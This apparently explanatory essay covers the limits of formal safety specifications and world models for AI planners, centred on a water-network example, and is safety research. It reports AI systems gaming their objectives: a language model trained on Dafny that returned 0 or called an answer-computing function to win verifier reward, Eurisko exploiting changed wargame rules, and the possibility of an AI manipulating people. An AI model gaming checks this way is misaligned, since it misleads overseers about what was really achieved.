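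OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had a subtler mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still believes the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

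#### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

A short theorem statement can rest on long definitions. Xena's post describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement takes a few lines, but about 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the groups on the list. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries.

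According to the post, the successful proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition were wrong, a real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

Linking a question to its formal version can also take longer than formalising the proof. Schmitt (2025) quotes a Lean forum post in which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled a challenge where an argument of fewer than ten lines reduced an advanced statement to a more elementary one. Volunteers formalised the eight-page proof of the elementary statement in six months, but the reduction took them more than a year.

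### When AI writes the specification

Language models can translate requirements into formulas, which people find hard to write. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that this has become popular, alongside older methods such as restricted forms of English. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) cautions that language models make mistakes in such translations and that the task needs accurate human supervision. The supervisor then has to read the resulting formula, a task that Siu and colleagues' participants did badly.

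The 13% from OpenAI's papers is not a general error rate for AI-written specifications, because unfinished work accounts for part of it. Older language models did much worse at writing planning models, most of which had valid syntax but the wrong meaning, though today's models should do better. In both sets of results, code that passed the automatic checks could still mean something other than what its readers would assume.

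Specifications for programs can be too weak in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose an AI writes a file-compression program and a specification requiring that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would meet this specification without saving any space, even though the specification sounds complete. Reviewers can look for such weaknesses by trying to satisfy a specification with something useless or harmful. For the water network, they could write a few schedules they know to be bad and check whether the constraints reject them.

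The Fermat proof suggests that AI-written statements do little harm when they are only steps toward a final statement written by people. Claude agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A mistake in one could waste time, but it couldn't make the final theorem false, because the kernel still had to check all the reasoning up to the statement people had written. A safety specification has no single final statement like this. Each constraint protects people from something, so a mistake in any one of them can let a harmful plan through.

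### Prime numbers and water outages

Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, and anyone can test a formal definition on cases with known answers, such as 7 and 9. Definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, are even safer because experts check them carefully and many people build on them, so a faulty definition is likely to cause trouble when someone tries to prove a familiar fact.

Suppose the utility defines an outage as two consecutive hours with pressure below 20 pounds per square inch, and forbids outages. The planner can still drop a street's pressure below that level every other hour, so the street has poor pressure for twelve hours a day but never has an outage by the utility's definition. Engineers can fix this by also limiting the total hours of low pressure, but then they have to decide how many hours are acceptable and whether an hour at a hospital counts the same as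 an hour at a garden centre. Two engineers who understand the formula perfectly may disagree about these decisions, and no proof can settle them.

A successful proof that a plan is harmless is no evidence that the definition of harm is right, because a definition that is too narrow makes the proof easier. In the classification of groups, by contrast, a wrong definition would probably make the proof fail.

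Mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a formal statement captures the intended question. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the result establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. The proof is valid either way. The critics could at least cite an official text, written by experts years earlier, that specifies which kind of existence counts, whereas a utility has no such text for "harm".

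Reviewers can misjudge objectives just as easily. The example network's objective subtracts $\lambda$ times the unmet demand from the score. Every symbol is clear, so a reviewer could approve it in a minute without noticing that it gives the same penalty whether 1,000 homes each go short by a tenth of a cubic metre or one hospital goes short by 100 cubic metres. If supplying the hospital costs slightly more because it stands on a hill, the planner will cut off the hospital first.

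## What happens when the objective and constraints leave something out?

Even when every line of the objective and constraints is correct and every reviewer understands it, the planner can return a plan that people would have rejected on sight, because nobody wrote down one of their concerns. Such omissions are harder to notice than misreadings, since a reviewer who misreads a clause can still discover the mistake by testing that clause.

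### Water that stands too long

The example network's constraints limit pressures and tank levels and require each tank to end the day at least as full as it began, but none limits how long water stays in a tank. Treated water usually contains a little chlorine to keep bacteria from growing, and the chlorine decays over a few days. Engineers can estimate the water's age by dividing the volume of water in a tank by the tank's daily inflow, so a tank that holds 500 cubic metres and takes in 500 a day has water about 24 hours old.

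Three of the 60 tanks stand on hills at the far edge of the network, where pumping is expensive. The homes near them can also draw water straight from the mains, so the cheapest plan is to fill the three tanks once and leave them alone. Their levels stay within the limits, they end each day as full as they started, and everyone has enough pressure. But the water in them goes stale, and it flows to people's taps on the first hot evening when the mains can't keep up.

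After some complaints, the reviewers add a constraint that the average age across all the tanks must not exceed 24 hours. The planner now keeps 57 tanks at 20 hours and three at 100:

$$\frac{57 \times 20 + 3 \times 100}{60} = 24$$

Fresh water costs money, so the planner uses the whole allowance. Bringing the 57 nearer tanks four hours under the cap is cheap, and it offsets leaving each hill tank 76 hours over it.

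The reviewers then apply the cap to each tank separately. Two of the hill tanks are close together and at nearly the same height, so the planner pumps the same water back and forth between them. Every transfer counts as inflow, which keeps the calculated age below 24 hours even when much of the water is a week old.

### Why patches fail

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what can happen when people see an AI choose a bad plan and add a penalty meant to exclude every plan of that kind. The AI may next choose the most similar plan that escapes the penalty.

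A new constraint removes some plans but leaves the rest in the same order. If refreshing the hill tanks is expensive, most plans that neglect them are cheap, so the plans that the new constraint narrowly fails to exclude still rank near the top. The constraint works only if it excludes every unacceptable plan that scores higher than the best acceptable one. If there are a million such unacceptable plans, a constraint that excludes 99.9% of them leaves a thousand, and the planner returns the highest-scoring of those.

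The reviewers would have done better to constrain the amount of chlorine at each tap, which was what they cared about, instead of the behaviour they had just seen. But the hydraulic model doesn't predict chlorine, so somebody would also have had to extend the world model.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could learn from many example patches to work out the restrictions people forgot, even ones very different from the examples, such as not imprisoning small children. It leaves the question open, partly because the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. One commenter gives the real example of Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote before he founded Cyc. Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and when people changed the rules, it found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

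### When does an omission do harm?

Most omissions are harmless, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when they aren't. In its model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1$ to $s_L$, and the total value $U(s)$ rises with each one. Resources are limited by the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are used up, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The AI's objective covers only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the AI keeps increasing that objective for as long as it can.

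If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could give up a little of it and spend the freed resources on one that the objective rewards.

That final state could still be a good one. The main theorem concerns how bad it can get. Pick any level of value $u$, however low. Full optimisation eventually leaves people at or below $u$ if two conditions hold:

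- For every level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the AI pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if returns diminish, meaning that the value people get from an attribute, per unit of resources spent on it, shrinks towards zero as they get more of it.

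Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, so the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table adds illustrative numbers, with a minimum of zero for each attribute.

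| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective increases the true value at first, so an early trial would look like a success. Further optimization then decreases it, and gaining the final 1% of the objective reduces the true value by about 12%.

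The theorem depends on the attributes competing for the same resources. Cheap power and fresh water compete in the hill tanks, but a planner saves nothing by neglecting the paint on the pump houses. The condition about floors is useful to reviewers because a constraint works as a floor. Putting a tolerable floor under everything the planner could trade away would limit the loss even with a poor objective, but people would still have to know what those things are.

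#### The remedies they prove

The simplest remedy is for the AI to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective is correct about the attributes it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

Another remedy is to keep rewriting the objective. If the AI may waste resources, this guarantees nothing, and the safest course is to switch it off at once. If the AI gives up an omitted attribute only to improve a listed one, people can make steady progress by listing whichever attributes currently give the most value for the resources they use. In the example, people should list revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to revise the objective in time.

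Combining the two methods leads all the way to the best possible state, if value and resource limits have suitably smooth, curved shapes.

The second and third remedies abandon one-time approval of the objective. They also assume that people can see all the attributes as the plan proceeds. A utility that doesn't measure chlorine at the edge of its network could revise its objective every week and still miss the stale water.

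### Where verified software fails

Formally verified software gives the best evidence of what happens when people write a specification and a machine checks everything against it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that run across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

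| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out a request only once if the network delivered it twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
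| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for protocol bugs, and found none. Even mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so the proofs were effective. The bugs they did find were in a small amount of code at the edges of the systems, where the proofs relied on assumptions about the network, the disk and the tools.

IronFleet's program did ignore duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues switched that feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. When they reported this, the developers replied that they already knew the specification didn't cover duplicates and that their definition of correctness didn't include them. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Users who expected each request to run only once would have been relying on behavior that the specification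 didn't guarantee.

One Verdi crash closely resembles the stale water case. When a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on the leading server ran out of memory. That function came from verified code, but nobody had specified how much memory it could use.

Recent cases are similar. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that had been promoted as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves, and one of these was a wrong constant. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a Claude agent ran 105 million tests on a verified file-compression program. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime,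 which every Lean program relies on, and a crash in a file parser that had no specification.

These studies don't give a failure rate for specifications, since the researchers deliberately looked for failures in edge cases. The studies do show that people can write non-trivial specifications that hold up, and that careful, expert teams leave things out.

### Gaps under optimisation

An optimiser is rewarded for finding gaps in its specification, whereas an ordinary program runs into them only by chance. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded it when the verifier accepted its work. The average reward on tasks kept out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1.

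The model achieved some of that gain without solving the tasks. The specification for one packing problem required only that the answer be at least zero, so the model returned 0 and received full reward. In other tasks, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan inspected only five tasks in detail, so nobody knows how much of the total gain came about this way.

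He then had another language model grade a larger collection of tasks and removed those with unfaithful, trivial or leaky specifications, which left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. In a new training run on these, the reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The remaining tasks were also harder, which accounts for part of the drop, but the first curve still made the model appear to learn to program much faster than it did.

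### Listing harms instead of values

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that a safety specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. It can state which conditions are acceptable in a particular setting and leave performance to a separate specification.

This makes the list much shorter, but an omission is no less serious. The water network's constraints were already a list of this kind.

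Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more cautious version, in which people write conditions sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. The utility could require every tank's daily inflow to stay within the range that operators used over the past ten years. This would have kept the hill tanks fresh without anyone thinking of chlorine, because the operators had been refreshing them already. Such a limit works much like leaving the omitted attributes unchanged.

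This rules out good new schedules along with the bad ones, so it loses some of the savings. A planner can also combine familiar actions in unfamiliar ways, as in Tian and colleagues' robot task.

### Goals that a planner can finish

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a planner can satisfy completely, to relieve optimisation pressure. In the recommendation example, the designers could ask for a combined revenue and engagement score of 10 rather than the highest possible score. The planner could then stop at the second row of the table, where the true value is 20. A target of 12 would give a true value of about 19.5, but a target of 14 would give 16, no better than the start. A modest target helps a lot, but the designers can't tell which targets are modest enough without knowing what the omitted attributes are worth.

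In the water network, the constraints are already bounded, and the pressure comes from the objective of minimizing cost. A bounded safety specification doesn't remove that pressure if the planner is allowed to pursue any objective within it.

Suppose the utility asked instead for any schedule costing less than $10,000 a day. If one such schedule in 20 left the hill tanks untouched, and the utility chose at random each day, the chance of four untouched days in a row would be one in 160,000. The cheapest schedule, by comparison, leaves them untouched every day. But real solvers don't choose at random. Most look for cheap schedules first, so they may still get below $10,000 by leaving the hill tanks untouched.

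### Looking for the gaps first

Reviewers can also search for a bad plan that the specification allows. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of search for Dafny programs. The tool alters a program slightly, checks whether the altered version still passes verification, and looks for an input on which the two versions give different answers. If it finds one for an altered version that passes, the specification doesn't determine the answer.

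One specification was for a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original program answers 462, but a version that always answers 0 also satisfies the specification. Of 3,910 specifications, 3,323 were weak in this sense. Among the single-program files that one benchmark labelled strong, 70.2% were weak. People who labelled a smaller collection by hand did better, but 19 of their 20 errors were also weak specifications labelled strong.

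The same test doesn't transfer directly to planning, because constraints on a pump schedule are supposed to allow many schedules, and somebody has to decide which of those are bad.

The method that Fonseca and colleagues used on IronFleet transfers better. They had a program disable parts of the code at random and checked whether verification still passed. The program needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to find a change that removed the protection against duplicates. A utility could do this with last year's schedules by deleting one routine action at a time and checking the result against the constraints. If it deleted the nightly pumping to a hill tank, every constraint would still hold, and an operator could then explain what the pumping was for.

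This finds concerns that current practice already addresses, even if nobody wrote them down. But someone would have to read through many harmless deletions, and the method can't find a harm that no past operator had to prevent.

Specifications that require too much are easier to find. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build verified software, audited its own specifications and found two that contradicted each other and seven that were false because they lacked a condition. Agents exposed these by proving them impossible to meet.

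### Asking how each part could go wrong

Industries that handle dangerous materials look for missing constraints before a bad plan reveals them. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant part by part and asks what would happen if each quantity were absent, too high, too low or reversed. A water engineer considering "no flow" into a hill tank would think of stale water. With 100 pumps and tanks, three quantities each and six such questions per quantity, the team would have 1,800 questions, which would take 150 hours at five minutes each.

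That is practical, and it would probably have caught this problem, which water engineers know well. The method relies on people recognising the consequences, so it works best in old industries, where people have learned them from past accidents. Reviewers also usually consider one departure from normal at a time, but a planner can cause harm by combining settings that are each normal. Finally, a team needs a definite list of parts to review a plant part by part, and there is no such list for an AI that acts across a whole economy.

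### Can anyone specify safety?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their framework but declined to become a co-author. He calls it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He accepts that formal methods suit closed, well-understood settings. But he objects that advocates have those settings in mind when they argue that the approach is feasible, and present-day general AI in mind when they argue that it is needed, and he wants to see a demonstration.

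Ammann had already replied to earlier versions of this criticism. Besides arguing for narrow, local definitions of safety, she points out that AI can help find gaps, and that most other approaches to AI safety also require people to say what they want from the AI. Many people can at least inspect a written specification. She agrees that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open. She thinks it suits electricity grids and supply chains, and that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

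Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann agree more than the word "risible" suggests. Hatfield-Dodds's claim is too strong if taken literally, since months of hostile testing found nothing wrong with the complicated protocols in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. But those specifications describe messages between computers, and bugs still appeared as soon as the software ran on a real network. Ammann's reply makes a fair comparison with other approaches, but it doesn't show that a specification is complete enough for people to stop looking at the plans.

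Her proposal is also meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. One critic asked how anybody would write a specification that prevents this. Restricting such a system to questions with a single provable answer would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out most of the work people might want from it. For anything broader, someone would have to define manipulation without a measurement comparable to a chlorine reading.

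## Can a cautious world model make its own errors harmless?

Engineers can't remove every error from a large world model, but they can try to control which way it errs. A sound overapproximation is a model that includes every outcome that can happen, and possibly some that can't. If a plan meets the constraints in every outcome such a model allows, it also meets them in reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness one step at a time. Leaving out probabilities, which their version includes, let $\alpha(x)$ be the model's description of a real state $x$. The model is sound if

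$$x \to x' \text{ can happen} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model allows } \alpha(x) \to \alpha(x')$$

By chaining these steps together, engineers can match every real course of events to one the model allows.

Suppose a tank has a capacity of 500 cubic metres, and the model records its level only as one of ten bands, each 50 cubic metres wide. The tank loses 10 cubic metres an hour. A tank in the 200–250 band might hold 205, so a sound model has to allow for it dropping a band within the hour. The model records only the new band, so it has to allow for another drop in the next hour. After four hours the tank has lost 40 cubic metres, but the model includes a nearly empty tank among the possibilities. This kind of rounding can make the model show a possible shortage when there is none, but it can't make the model rule out a real one.

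### Declining to give a probability

Suppose the utility doesn't know which of 100 streets will install roof tanks. It might enter a probability of 50% for each street to express its ignorance. If the model treats the streets as independent, this implies only about a one-in-25,000 chance that 70 or more will install tanks, and a planner could rely on that. A model that allows any number of streets from 0 to 100, without assigning probabilities to those numbers, doesn't make that prediction.

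A credal set combines both kinds of uncertainty. It is a set of probability distributions, which can be narrow where people know the odds and wide where they don't. The planner scores each plan by the worst distribution in the set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[U \mid \pi\big]$$

Suppose a schedule with rapid pressure changes saves $300 a day but may burst an old joint, which would cost $20,000. If the model puts the daily chance of a burst at 1%, the schedule gains $100 a day on average. If the model allows any chance from 0.1% to 5%, the average ranges from a gain of $280 to a loss of $700. The planner judges the schedule by the worst case, the $700 loss, and rejects it. A limit on the probability of an outage must likewise hold under every distribution the model allows.

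This rule could have prevented the mistake with pump 17, where the planner assumed an efficiency of 95% at a flow nobody had tested. If the model had given a range of 30% to 95% at that flow, the night's pumping could have used up to 654 kilowatt-hours. At the usual flow, where engineers had measured 78% to 82%, it would have used at most 252. The planner would therefore have kept the old routine, even if nobody knew that the true efficiency at low flow was 35%.

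### Leaving people's behaviour open

The range of human behaviour that Dalrymple and colleagues would write into the model works the same way, because the plan has to be safe under every behaviour in that range. How useful this is depends on the range. Suppose a district has 5,000 homes, each able to draw one cubic metre an hour, and its mains can deliver 1,200. If the model lets every home draw its maximum at once, no schedule can meet the demand. But if the utility caps the district's total in the model at 1,100 cubic metres an hour, somewhat above the recorded peak of 900, it can find a schedule without specifying how much each home draws.

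That range would also cover residents who install roof tanks and move their demand to the night, even if nobody had thought of them. It would fail if 5,000 small pumps, each drawing 0.3 cubic metres an hour, all switched on at midnight, because demand would then reach 1,500 cubic metres an hour.

### The price of caution

The simplest precaution is to assume that every pump performs badly. Planning for an efficiency of 70% instead of 80% raises the predicted energy use by about 14% (80/70 ≈ 1.14). When all the pumps get the same adjustment, the predicted cost of every schedule rises by the same proportion, so the planner will usually return the same schedule with a larger budget.

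The adjustment matters more when energy use is limited. Suppose each of the 40 pumps would use 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day at 80% efficiency, and the utility may use at most 43,000 a day in total. If the planner assumes 70% for every pump, the total is 45,714, so it rejects a schedule that would probably have stayed within the limit.

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less costly method in 2004, in *The Price of Robustness*. The planner guards against a chosen number $\Gamma$ of bad pumps, whichever ones would do the most harm. With $\Gamma = 20$ the total is 42,857, which is within the limit. If the errors are independent, and each pump is as likely to use less than predicted as more, the chance of exceeding that total is at most

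$$e^{-\Gamma^{2}/(2n)} = e^{-400/80} \approx 0.7\%$$

where $n$ is the number of pumps. This halves the cost of caution, but reviewers now have to confirm that the errors are independent. If all 40 efficiency figures came from the same optimistic brochure, 40 pumps could be bad at once.

Real problems can need some protection even when their data are very accurate. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard test collection. They made random changes of up to 0.01% to the numbers that looked like measurements and left the structural ones alone. According to their later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), the original solutions to 13 of the 90 problems then each violated at least one constraint by more than half of the required amount.

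An error that small can matter when a constraint depends on the difference between two large numbers. If two quantities of about 10,000 must differ by at least 1, a change of 0.01% in either can remove the whole difference. Optimisers make this more likely because they push solutions up to the limits set by the constraints.

When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski guarded the solutions to these problems against errors ten times as large (0.1%), the objective's value never worsened by more than 1%.

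Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed an antenna from 40 rings to suppress signals from unwanted directions. With no errors in its settings, the optimal design reduced the unwanted signal to 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the figure rose to between 97 and 536. A design that guarded against every combination of errors achieved 0.110, and one that assumed random errors achieved 0.065. Both performed almost as well with errors of up to 2%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that the second, less conservative design is justified only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare.

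### Staying close to the evidence

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from recorded data without trying anything new, needs the same kind of caution. Suppose the model predicts a value $\hat V(\pi)$ for each plan, and an error bar $\Gamma(\pi)$ is always at least as large as the true error. A pessimistic planner returns the plan $\hat\pi$ with the highest value of $\hat V - \Gamma$. If $\pi^{*}$ is the plan that is really best, then

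$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi)-\Gamma(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi^{*})-\Gamma(\pi^{*}) \;\ge\; V(\pi^{*})-2\,\Gamma(\pi^{*})$$

The outer steps use the error bar, and the middle one uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic score. The loss therefore depends only on the size of the best plan's error bar. In Ross and Bagnell's theorem, the loss also depended on how far the chosen plan departed from the data, which reviewers couldn't calculate in advance.

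Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version for plans with many steps. They assume the data came from the system in question, but not that the data cover it well. They also prove that no method can do much better with the same data in one mathematically convenient class of problems. Pessimism eliminates the loss from bad plans that look good by chance, but not the loss from having too little data about good ones. A utility with poor records would therefore miss some savings, but it wouldn't mistake an untested schedule for a good one.

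The error bars have to hold for every plan at once. If errors in predicted daily cost are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100, a margin of $196 covers a single schedule 95% of the time. To cover all of a million schedules at once 95% of the time, the margin has to be about $545 if their errors are independent.

Working systems estimate the error instead of proving a bound on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

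$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $u$ measures uncertainty, often by how much several models trained on the same data disagree. People choose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. *WOMBET* (2026) proves that planning with a suitable penalty maximises a lower bound on the true result.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used this penalty in a learned model of a four-legged robot. Raising $\lambda$ narrowed the gap between predicted performance and performance in a simulator, but it also lowered the predicted performance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied a similar penalty to a learned objective, reducing the scores of language-model answers when those scores were uncertain.

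Disagreement between models often indicates large errors, but *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that performance often suffers when the uncertainty estimate is inaccurate. A penalty based on disagreement would probably fail for Pump 17. Ten straight lines fitted to different samples of last year's readings would all predict an efficiency near 95% at low flow, so the penalty there would be small despite the large error.

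Pessimism can also prevent a planner from finding a better option. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. In the records, one machine pays out half the time, and nobody has played the other. With a large enough penalty, the planner plays the first machine for all 100 turns, however good the second is. A planner that averages over the possibilities tries the second machine a few times and then keeps to the better one.

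Their method, which applies this averaging to harder tasks, was competitive with the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven. It did especially well where the recorded behaviour was poor. However, a bad turn on a slot machine costs little money, and a water utility can't test a risky schedule as freely if a failure would contaminate the supply.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

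A quantiliser is cautious without needing an error bar for each plan. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015). People supply a distribution $D$ of ordinary plans, such as the schedules human operators would write. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top 10%, weighted by how common they are in $D$.

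No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in $D$. For any hidden cost $c$ that is never negative, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

If one in 1,000 of the operators' schedules would leave a hill tank stagnant, the quantiliser picks such a schedule at most once in 100 times, even if nobody has written a constraint about stagnant water. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, whereas a strong optimiser might pick only from the bad options.

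Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with misleading written objectives. In one, the objective rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so a strong optimiser made it lean until it fell over. Quantilisers beat full optimisation on the real goal in all three tasks. Against the fairer baseline of simply imitating the human demonstrations, the strictest quantiliser did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two.

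The guarantee weakens when a system makes many choices. Suppose the water becomes unsafe only after four consecutive days of neglect, and operators neglect the tank on one day in 1,000, independently each day. The chance that they neglect it on all of any given four days is one in a trillion. A quantiliser that chooses each day separately can make neglect ten times as likely on each day, which raises this chance to one in 100 million. That is 10,000 times the original risk, rather than the ten times allowed for a single choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to multi-step planning, under an assumption about how harms in different rounds are related, and gives an efficient algorithm.

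The ordinary plans also have to be safe enough to begin with. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs and a starting distribution whose true average reward is 0.31. A method that could make only limited changes to that distribution reached a score of 0.87 on a faulty objective, while its true reward fell to 0.04, because the objective was wrong about an output that the method could easily reach within those limits.

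Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts useful planning along with harmful planning. This is a reasonable objection to using quantilisers everywhere, but it is weaker for a utility whose operators already write good schedules.

### Would the model allow everything?

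A world model that allows every outcome is sound but vacuous, because no plan can be proved safe under it. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people can build models of complicated, open domains that are both sound and non-vacuous. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time directly examining what could go wrong.

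Ammann replies that the model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, it can give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a future temperature without predicting the exact temperature. She limits the claim to domains that scientists understand well and where small differences don't grow chaotically. She also considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do.

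Their disagreement is clearest in biology. Hatfield-Dodds objects to a proposal that DNA-making machines should prove their products safe for humans. He argues that nobody knows what much of human RNA does, and he thinks the proof would require far more microbiology and quantum chemistry than exists. Ammann answers that people could rule out infection without simulating a whole body, by checking every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it enter.

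Her proposal is a good example of overapproximation, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin would need another check. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current abilities.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* adds that if such proofs were practical, well-known examples should already exist, because they would be very valuable. Today's drones don't come with proofs that they can't crash. Ammann points to work in passenger aviation and railways, which supports her claim about engineered systems but doesn't settle whether anyone could build a sound and useful model of a whole economy.

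Ammann's case is stronger for systems that people can measure and correct than for those where they have to commit to a plan and wait, because uncertainty can build up when nothing corrects it. Suppose a tank holds 500 cubic metres of water and its district uses between 90 and 110 an hour. Under a fixed pumping schedule, the range of possible volumes widens by 20 cubic metres an hour, so after 25 hours it is as wide as the whole tank. If the plan instead starts the pump whenever the volume drops to 200 cubic metres, the range stays narrow indefinitely, provided the pump can keep up with demand.

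### Checking that the truth is inside

With a cautious model, reviewers have to confirm that each range contains the true value, which is often easier than confirming an exact number. An engineer who doesn't know that pump 17's efficiency at low flow is 35% might still be confident that it is between 20% and 90%. If the range is too wide, the utility loses some savings, but the plan is still safe.

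A range that is too narrow gives no such protection. If the reviewers had allowed 85% to 95% at low flow, the worst predicted energy use would have been 231 kilowatt-hours, still less than the 252 for the usual routine. The cautious planner would have run the pump at low flow, and the meter would have recorded 561. Because a cautious planner prefers plans with a good worst case, it still tends to select plans that rest on mistakes, but the mistakes are now ranges that are too narrow.

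Reviewers also need every range that a plan depends on to contain the truth. If a model has 10,000 ranges, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of containing the truth, the chance that they all do is about one in 22,000. Wider ranges would improve those odds but leave fewer plans that pass.

Widening a model's numerical ranges doesn't account for some errors. The water model omitted the non-return valve at pump 23, so it allowed water to run downhill through the idle pump. Adding 20% to every demand and subtracting 20% from every pump's output would not have corrected this. The model needed to include the possibility that no water could flow that way, and somebody had to think of that before choosing any numbers.

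Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. But Ammann's guarantee holds only if the model is sound, so monitoring is a sensible way to test that assumption. A single reading outside a predicted range proves the range wrong, while readings inside it are much weaker evidence that the range is right, since they may all come from familiar conditions.

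## What happened when spacecraft operators approved inputs and never saw the plan?

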